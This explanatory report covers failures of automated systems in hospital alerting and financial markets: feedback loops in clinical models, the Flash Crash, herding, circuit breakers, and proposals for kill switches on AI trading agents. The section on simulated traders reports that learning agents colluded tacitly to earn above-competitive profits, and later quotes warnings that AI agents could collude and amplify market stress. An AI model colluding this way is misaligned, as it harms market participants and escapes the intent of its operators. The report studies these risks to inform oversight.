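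The method helps reduce interruptions, and it needed only reporting tools and meetings that Mayo already had. It is less suited to finding silent failures, because an alert that never fires has no overrides and ranks last. A hospital could sort the same inventory in reverse to look first at alerts that have stopped firing. The researchers also found that responsibility for an alert became unclear after launch, and they recommend giving each one a permanent owner in clinical practice.

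A vendor that monitors its own system has an interest in favourable results, so Feng and colleagues would have an independent body do the monitoring. However, a vendor can combine data from many hospitals and may notice a rare problem sooner.

### When a working model looks wrong

Outcomes become a misleading test of a model once staff act on its predictions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure, and 40 of them would develop it without treatment. Nurses respond to the alerts by giving fluids, which prevents half of these cases, so only 20 patients develop it. The model now appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

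Retraining the model on those records makes it predict a 20% risk for such patients. If the alert threshold is 30%, the new model does not flag them, staff no longer treat them early, and 40 in 100 again become ill. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models paired with the most successful treatments may therefore look the least accurate.

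*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes how this could happen on a yearly schedule. Each January, family doctors receive scores for their patients' risk of emergency admission, and they adjust drugs or treat high blood pressure in response. Each December, the developers train the next model on that year's records. Those records include patients who have already benefited from the old model's scores, but ordinary records don't identify them.

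In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated critical care admissions at Mount Sinai and Beth Israel Deaconess and measured changes in specificity while holding sensitivity at 90%. A single retraining of a model that predicted death reduced its specificity by 9% to 39%, depending on how well the treatment worked and how often clinicians followed the model. Building that model after the hospital had used a kidney injury model reduced its specificity by 8% to 15%. When both models ran at once, each lowered the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Real hospitals seldom know how well a recommendation will work or how often clinicians will follow it, so they cannot tell where in these ranges they would fall.

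A harmful model can look accurate for a similar reason. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital does not offer them ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts that such patients have no chance of survival. Its predictions match the outcomes perfectly, even if some of those patients could have survived with treatment.

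The first protection is a record of which predictions staff saw and what they did next. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes the researchers' advice that health systems promptly begin tracking the patients whose care a prediction affected. Without that record, a later team cannot exclude those patients from the training data or adjust for their treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend measuring how often clinicians follow the model. If clinicians usually follow it and the predicted events become rarer, an apparent loss of accuracy may mean that the model is helping to prevent those events.

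Withholding predictions for a random group of patients gives the cleanest measurement. Feng and colleagues consider this the best approach statistically but question its ethics, because those patients lose a warning that may help them. It can also be slow. At a hospital with 66 sepsis cases a month, withholding alerts from 5% of patients would provide about three cases a month, so it would take about nine years to collect the 369 needed to estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. Randomising whole wards or hospitals is faster, but Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials still take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

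Another option is a model that predicts what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment, so that treatment no longer distorts the comparison. Training one properly requires data from a randomised trial or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. A hospital that lacks trial data and can't justify such assumptions should at least avoid retraining its model automatically whenever measured accuracy drops.

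A similar problem arises in trading, where firms often compare what an algorithm paid with the day's average market price, even though a large buyer helps to set that average. Suppose a share costs $100 when an order arrives in the morning, the algorithm does half of the day's buying at $101, and everyone else trades at $100. The average is $100.50, so the algorithm seems to have overpaid by 50 cents a share, but it paid $1 more than the price when the order arrived.

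### What trading records and medicine does not

After a failure in the US stock market, regulators can reconstruct what happened from the Consolidated Audit Trail. It covers every order, cancellation, modification and trade in US shares and exchange-listed options, according to the page *Consolidated Audit Trail* by FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. The 2010 Flash Crash prompted the audit trail's creation, and the SEC approved the plan in 2016.

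US clock standards are stricter for exchanges than for brokers. WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* reports that exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official US time. The standard for many brokers' clocks is 500 times looser, at 50 milliseconds (Federal Register, 2017). The clocks of two compliant brokers could therefore differ by up to a tenth of a second, about the time Knight's router took to make 150 trades. As a result, investigators cannot always tell from brokers' clocks alone which firm acted first.

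The SEC (2026) began a full review of the trail in April, noting that annual costs had grown well beyond its original estimate, partly because trading had increased so much. *The CAT's Ninth Life*, by the law firm Katten, reports that the SEC is asking whether to eliminate the trail and rely on other records. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has urged the SEC not to dismantle it further. The trail records what firms did and when, but a firm still needs its own logs to find out which line of code caused an action.

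Medicine has no comparable record across hospitals. For individual systems, *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends a similar searchable log of inputs, outputs, system states and errors, all timestamped by one synchronised clock. Few organisations have published results from such monitoring. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes one effort to monitor an AI agent inside a patient record system. It found many proposed frameworks but little data from working ones, and concludes that hospitals cannot rely only on later audits or user complaints to monitor quality.

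Medicine instead has incident reporting. US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, but can choose whether to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. These duties don't cover CDS software that is legally exempt from device regulation. Reporting also depends on somebody suspecting the software, which is unlikely when a patient with sepsis deteriorates after a low risk score.

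Voluntary schemes accept a wider range of reports. ECRI (2026), a US patient safety organisation, has run a free and confidential service for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. Its staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about hazards. In August 2026, ECRI added a route for suspected AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. It noted that no central body in healthcare tracks how often AI tools make errors or how often those errors reach patients.

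With the announcement, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

These figures are weak evidence of how often AI is wrong. They count respondents, so someone who saw one error in 10,000 outputs counts the same as someone who saw a hundred. Nobody verified the errors, and respondents could not report those they had missed. ECRI does not explain how it recruited respondents, and people who had seen an AI error may have been more likely to answer. It also published the results to promote its own service. The 35% who were unsure are perhaps the most informative group, because they could not tell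 whether their hospitals had a problem even though it is their job to know.

Hospitals cannot work out a tool's error rate from staff reports. If staff notice half of a tool's errors and report one in ten of those they notice, there are 20 errors for every report. A hospital that trains its staff to report errors may appear to become more dangerous because it receives more reports. Reports are more useful for finding new kinds of fault, since one good description can prompt other hospitals to check the same rule.

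### Repairing more than the exact fault

Knight Capital's loss of nearly $7.5 million from leftover test data was a warning, ten months before its collapse. The firm responded with three repairs to the quoting system and its procedures:

| Problem exposed in October 2011 | Knight's repair | A repair that would also cover other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Live software accepted test data | A line on a checklist | A label on test data that live systems reject |
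| The system kept quoting after trades at wrong prices | An automatic stop in that system | An automatic stop in every system that sends orders |
| Losses could grow without a limit | Operation during market hours only | A firm-wide capital limit that blocks orders |

Each of Knight's repairs made sense for the quoting system, but none applied to the router that failed in August 2012. The router failed during market hours, used no test data, and kept sending orders after millions of trades. The SEC concluded that Knight's changes after earlier incidents were designed only to prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring". The desk that lost the $7.5 million had more erroneous trades in the months before July 2012, when Knight finally added the desk to the written description of its controls.

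The later loss was about 60 times the earlier one, though the connection between them looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Checking which other systems could fail in the same way takes little effort, even if a firm cannot rebuild all its controls after every small loss. Brigham's researchers made this check after the thyroid alert failed, which is how they found that the lead alert was not firing.

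## Preventing and halting cascades across many systems

A firm can fix every fault in its own systems and still take part in a cascade that no single system caused. Each trading program may do what its owner intended, but its orders change the prices that other firms' programs read, and their reactions change the prices again.

Leveraged exchange-traded funds are a simple example. Suppose a fund promises twice the daily return of a share index. It has $100 million of investors' money and holds $200 million of shares. If the index falls by 5%, the shares are worth $190 million and the investors' money is worth $90 million. To get back to a ratio of two, the fund has to sell $10 million of shares into a falling market. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, recent volatility in South Korea provided evidence that such rebalancing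 can amplify falls in share prices. Hedge funds reducing their borrowing also amplified falls in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections. In both cases, little of the stress spread to other markets.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In the best-documented cascade, on 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

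Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against further falls. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using human traders and algorithms that took price and time into account.

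| Time | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The sell programme starts, and fast traders are among the first buyers |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they hold, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
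| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, usually hold small positions for short periods. They had built up about 3,300 contracts, less than a twentieth of what the programme had to sell. When they began to sell, the buyers were often other high-frequency traders, who immediately sold again. This "hot potato" trading, as the regulators called it, produced a lot of volume but took almost no contracts off the market.

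The sell programme sold more as that volume rose, as if the market could absorb the extra sales. If each contract it sold leads to v contracts of trading, including the original sale, the programme responds by selling 0.09v more. At v = 10, the feedback formula gives ten contracts sold for each contract of ordinary selling. Above about 11, sales would keep accelerating until something else stopped them. The regulators did not publish a value for v, but a limit on price or total selling speed would have contained the loop whatever v was.

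In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied the exchange's transaction records for the day of the crash and the three days before it. They sorted trading accounts by behaviour and identified 16 as high-frequency traders. These traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. They had always kept small positions and sold quickly when prices turned against them, which had caused no trouble on days when there were enough slower investors to buy from them.

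By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. A second shortage of buyers then developed in individual shares. Many firms' systems stopped automatically because bad data could have caused such large price moves, and staff had to check before restarting them. Each stop protected its own firm, much as a kill switch does, but together the stops removed the buyers that the market needed.

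Some market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) had left placeholder quotes at absurd prices because exchange rules required them to quote something. With no other buyers left, orders to sell at any price were filled at those quotes, and Accenture shares briefly traded at one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices that differed by at least 60% from their values moments earlier.

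### What remains disputed about the cause

CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, objected that the sell programme made up less than 9% of volume while it ran and that other traders were selling too. But hot-potato trading inflated the volume, so net sales are a better measure. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were mainly selling sold about 80,000 contracts, and those who were mainly buying bought about 50,000. The programme accounted for 35,000 of the sales, so without it the buyers could in principle have absorbed the rest. This assumes that everyone else would have traded the same way, which nobody can check.

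Nanex, a market data company, argued from the trade records that the programme mostly waited for buyers and did not push prices down directly. The programme's orders could still have discouraged buyers, but selling this way is a less convincing trigger than selling at any available price.

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which here meant placing large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. His program was active on 6 May 2010 but was off during the steepest fall. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) judged it very unlikely that his orders caused the crash, and put more weight on market conditions and the way the large sale was carried out.

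Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) reported that VPIN, an indicator based on the imbalance between buying and selling, had signaled trouble hours earlier. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) recalculated it and found that it peaked after the crash. Because VPIN's signal depends so much on how researchers calculate it, it is a poor trigger for an automatic halt.

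The evidence suggests that the five-second pause helped stop the fall in E-mini futures. Buyers returned during or just after it, and the price began to recover even though the sell programme kept running until about 2:51. But this was a single event, and there was no comparison market without a pause. The pause also covered only the futures, and individual shares traded at their worst prices after it, while the E-mini was already recovering.

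### Shared models and herding

Programs can also fail together without reading one another's orders, if they share a model, a data source or a way of measuring risk. Suppose 100 firms each place a net order that varies from day to day with a standard deviation of $10 million. If their decisions are independent, most of the orders cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of $100 million. If each pair of firms has a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because many of them use the same model, the standard deviation of the total is:

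$10 million × √[100 × (1 + 99 × 0.25)] ≈ $507 million

Each firm takes no more risk than before, and its own test results would look the same, but the market has to absorb swings five times as large.

Falling prices can then trigger more sales. If every $100 million of sales lowers prices enough to trigger another $60 million, an initial sale of $100 million leads to $250 million of sales in total. If a shared model makes more firms react at the same price, and each $100 million triggers another $90 million instead, the total is $1 billion.

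In August 2007, forced selling may have spread losses among hedge funds that traded shares by statistical rules. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of this kind. It lost 6.9% in three days, while the broad market moved much less, and regained 5.9% on the fourth. They suggest that one large fund sold its holdings quickly, which caused losses at funds with similar holdings and forced them to sell too. They inferred this from prices, without seeing the funds' accounts, but the quick rebound fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies.

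Buying models from different vendors may do less than expected to prevent cascades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Answering such questions is very different from trading, but a regulator that measures a market's variety by counting vendors would probably overestimate it.

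Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr also warned in November 2026 that greater reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). In the Fed's latest survey of market contacts, 87% named AI as a salient risk, but that figure also covers concerns about cyberattacks, AI-related debt and a possible fall in AI companies' earnings.

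### What simulated traders do

Nobody can safely test a cascade on a real market, so researchers build artificial ones. Many use Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a score for each action in each situation and updates it after every attempt:

new score = old score + α × (reward + γ × best score in the next situation − old score)

Here α sets how quickly the agent learns, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The agent repeats actions that have earned rewards, without modeling the market.

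In a 2026 experiment, researchers at the European Central Bank compared Q-learning agents with language-model agents. The Q-learning agents coordinated into run-like behaviour, while the language-model agents varied more in how they behaved.

Trial-and-error learning can produce a run on a fund. Suppose investors can leave with $100 or stay. Those who stay receive $105 if most others stay too, but $80 if most leave, because the fund has to sell assets cheaply to pay them. If x is the chance that most leave, staying returns 105 − 25x dollars on average, which is more than $100 only when x is below 20%. Agents that start by choosing at random will often see half or more of the others leave. They learn to leave, which raises x further, and they may end in a permanent run even though they would all be better off if everyone stayed.

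The simulated outcome depends on the payoffs and on how the agents learned, both of which the researchers choose. A simulation can show that a run is possible and which conditions encourage it, but not how likely one is in real markets. Variation among language-model agents makes them less likely to act all at once, but it also makes it harder for a firm to predict what its own agent will do in a crisis.

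Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simulated traders learned to coordinate although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. The traders were Q-learning speculators that had private information about an asset's value and traded repeatedly in the same market. They learned to react less to their information and made more than competitive profits. Vigorous competition would have moved the price quickly to the asset's value and left little profit.

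The study found two ways this could happen, which it calls artificial intelligence and artificial stupidity. In the first, prices were fairly easy to read, so an agent could detect from an unusual price that a rival had traded aggressively and do the same in response, which made restraint worthwhile for both. In the second, random trading made prices noisy, and an agent that tried a large trade at an unlucky moment gave that trade a low score and rarely tried it again. All the agents shared this bias, so they all became too cautious.

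This behaviour makes prices less informative and reduces liquidity, so large trades move the price more. A less liquid market is more exposed to a crash, although the behaviour is not itself a crash. The agents trained for a very long time in a market whose rules never changed, against rivals that learned in the same way. Real firms use different methods, and their data go out of date.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, gave language models a trading task that earlier researchers had used to study herding in people. The models relied more on their private information than people had and followed the crowd less. But the models did herd when instructed to maximise profit in a setting where following others was profitable. A firm's instructions may therefore affect herding as much as its choice of model.

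The Bank of England is running its own simulations, called Project Logos, with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. Business Quarter reports that AI agents act as portfolio managers in the experiments. Breeden says the aim is to learn which features of an agent's design drive herding. The results could give supervisors, for example, a list of instructions or data sources that make agents sell together.

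### One vendor's model in hundreds of hospitals

The hospital software market is also concentrated. KLAS, a healthcare research company, estimated that Epic supplied software to about 42% of US acute-care hospitals at the end of 2024. If Epic's sepsis model misses a certain kind of patient, it can miss them in every hospital that uses it.

When many hospitals use the same sepsis software, its errors can recur across them, but one error does not cause another. A missed case in Ohio does not change the next patient's score in Oregon. The harm grows in proportion to the number of hospitals, whereas in a market each sale can lower the price and make the next sale more likely. Hospitals also differ in their thresholds and tuning, so the same software may miss different patients at each one.

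A second opinion is less likely to catch a missed diagnosis when both opinions rely on the same model. Suppose a model detects 60% of sepsis cases, and a patient with sepsis moves to another hospital that runs the same model on the same readings. Both hospitals would miss 40% of such patients, compared with 16% if they used models that were equally accurate but made independent errors.

Problems at one hospital can spread to others when patients go elsewhere. In May 2021, a ransomware attack disrupted a hospital group in San Diego for about a month. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) reports that ambulance arrivals rose by 35% at two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked. If a faulty alert led a hospital to fill its beds with patients who did not need them, its neighbours could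 see a similar effect. This feedback acts over hours and only as far as an ambulance can drive, but it becomes much more serious when the neighbours depend on the same vendor and fail at the same time.

An outage therefore resembles a market-wide failure more closely than a wrong prediction does. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Tully and colleagues (2025) detected disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. Finance has the same exposure, and the Bank of England cites recent failures at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of one provider affecting many firms at once. The Bank expects the UK's regime for critical third parties to address only some of the risks from AI providers. From March 2027, new reporting rules will help UK authorities see which firms depend on which suppliers.

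A vendor can limit repeated errors by releasing updates in stages. If a bad update to Epic's sepsis model takes a week to notice, releasing it at once to all 731 hospitals with the second version would cause 5,117 hospital-days of faulty output. Releasing it to ten hospitals first would cause 70. Staging works for obvious faults but would have done little about a silent one, such as the failure of Brigham's amiodarone alert. Central supply also lets the vendor repair a fault everywhere as soon as one hospital finds it. Contracts should therefore require the vendor to tell all its customers promptly about any fault one of them reports.

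### How price bands and market-wide halts work

A circuit breaker halts or restricts trading after a large price move, regardless of which program caused the move or whether that program was faulty. This is its main advantage in a cascade where every program worked as designed.

In the US, the rule for single securities is called Limit Up-Limit Down. Exchanges introduced it in 2013 to replace a simpler pause rule adopted after the Flash Crash. The rule bans trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes, normally 5% either side for shares in large companies and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can sell them for less than $95. If sellers are still waiting at $95 after 15 seconds, trading in the shares pauses for five minutes on every exchange and restarts with an auction.

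The band moves with the price, so it stops jumps but not steady slides. A share that loses 1% a minute would lose 45% of its value in an hour without ever touching the band, because it would stay within about 3% or 4% of its recent average.

The market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. In 2010, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and a fall of that size did not stop trading after 2:30 p.m., so the rule did not halt trading during the Flash Crash.

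The current market-wide halt came into use four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On two of the four days, prices fell well below the level at which trading had stopped. Investors had good reasons to think companies were worth less, and a 15-minute halt could not change those reasons, so the further falls do not necessarily mean the halts failed. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but its members had helped design and run the system, and they had no comparable days without a halt. A pause probably helps most when prices fall because buyers are temporarily absent, as in the Flash Crash,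 since it gives them time to return.

### Whether traders rush ahead of a halt

A known threshold can also encourage the selling it is meant to stop. A trader who fears being unable to sell after a 7% fall has a reason to sell at 6%, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's new trading halts appear to have produced a cascade of selling in January 2016. The rules stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rules, and again on 7 January. On 7 January, its loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes of trading resuming, and the market closed for the day less than half an hour after it had opened. Regulators suspended the rules that night. The thresholds were so close that investors who had waited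 through the first halt knew they might have only moments to sell before the second. But share prices were also falling for other reasons that week, and they kept falling after the rules were suspended.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, and a market with a circuit breaker is more likely to reach that threshold than one without. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) tested for the effect in Taiwan, where daily limits then kept prices within 7% of the previous close. It found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. This fits poorly with the panic explanation, which predicts the strongest effect when prices fall.

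Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied the pauses in trading of individual shares that the US introduced after the Flash Crash. They compared price moves that led to a pause with similar moves that did not. Pauses tended to break the price trend and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices were higher afterwards.

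Together, the studies support using halts to stop a runaway price, but not to calm the market. The magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt and so push the price toward it, is a reason to set thresholds far from ordinary prices and far from each other. Prices then seldom get near the first threshold, and after a first halt traders have less reason to hurry to trade before the next. Fast AI traders could strengthen the effect, because a program that has learned from past halts may react within milliseconds as the price nears a threshold.

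### The halts of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 opened sharply lower in New York. The drop did not reach the 7% threshold for a market-wide halt. But Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, according to a research note that SEC staff published that December. Most of those securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share.

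A market maker can price such a fund by adding up the value of its shares. That morning, many of the shares had not opened yet or were themselves paused. Market makers therefore could not tell what the funds were worth or protect themselves by trading the shares, and many pulled back from trading. As a result, one large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about 8% at its lowest point and another fell by about 26%, although they owned nearly the same shares.

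The pauses also triggered more pauses. When a fund reopened after five minutes with few buyers, its price jumped again and hit the new band, which stopped trading again. Each rule worked as written, but they were designed for trouble in one security while the rest of the market traded normally.

Exchanges changed several of these rules over the next two years. If a share does not trade at the opening, its first band now uses the previous day's closing price, which avoids bands based on an unrepresentative early quote. After a pause, other exchanges must wait until the security's main exchange reopens it. If the auction does not produce a price within set limits, the main exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the limits. The New York Stock Exchange also dropped a rule that let it open shares on volatile days without first publishing a price indication.

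No later day has tested all the changes under the same conditions. March 2020 was more volatile, but the market-wide halts stopped all trading at once, so the prices of funds and of the shares they held could not drift apart in the same way. As Perrow's theory implies, the bands are also another part that can fail, because they depend on a data feed. On 3 June 2024, a software fault in that feed led to trading halts in about 40 stocks, and Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares appeared to have lost 99% of their value.

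### What central banks propose for AI agents

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank has since become more concerned. In March 2026, the committee asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In April, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and pointed to its tests of herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

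Breeden went furthest in June, when she said the Bank could use its simulations to explore whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She said it could also explore whether to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. She presented both as research questions and did not propose a rule.

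Hall sounded more worried in November than he had a year earlier. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's view that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. In its record later that month, the committee called for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing of AI models, but accepted that these measures cannot prevent all disruption.

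A market-wide off switch for AI agents would be harder to build than a price-based halt because the operator would have to know which orders come from the faulty model. EU rules already require firms to identify the algorithm behind an order, but two firms can give different names to algorithms that rely on the same language model. Business Quarter notes that institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority.

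Switching off the right agents could still do damage. If agents that use one model supply 40% of the buy orders in a falling share, stopping them would remove those orders and leave some firms with half of a paired trade. The Flash Crash became worse when many firms' systems withdrew at once, each for sensible reasons. A safer design would stop the agents from adding to their positions but let them reduce positions slowly, and the simulations could test this beforehand.

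Circuit breakers already apply to AI agents, since a price band blocks an order regardless of who or what sent it. The case for a new control is stronger where there is no price to measure, as with bank deposits. CNA reports that Barr warned that even legitimate agents acting quickly for bank customers could accelerate bank runs. A bank may learn of a run only from the withdrawals.

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), an article on Bank Underground, the blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views, suggests that payment networks could provide a kill switch for AI agents. Agents depend on networks such as Visa and SWIFT, so withdrawing their access could stop them. The article argues that even imperfect enforcement could slow unwanted behaviour. But the networks would need to distinguish payments made by agents from those made by people, and a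 sudden cut-off could block a customer's rent payment as well as halt a run on a bank.

A cascade can happen without autonomous AI. The program that sold 75,000 contracts in 2010 followed one fixed rule about volume. Many practitioners, including the human traders St. Clair interviewed, think these concerns are premature, and they may be right about agents that invent and carry out their own strategies. But a firm can already check whether its execution algorithms have a price limit, and what they would do if most of the volume they follow came from other algorithms.

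Regulators may also get better evidence before agents trade widely. According to Legal 500, the FCA confirmed in October 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A near-miss at one firm could reveal a fault that other firms share, provided the firm names the underlying model in its report and the FCA warns the others.
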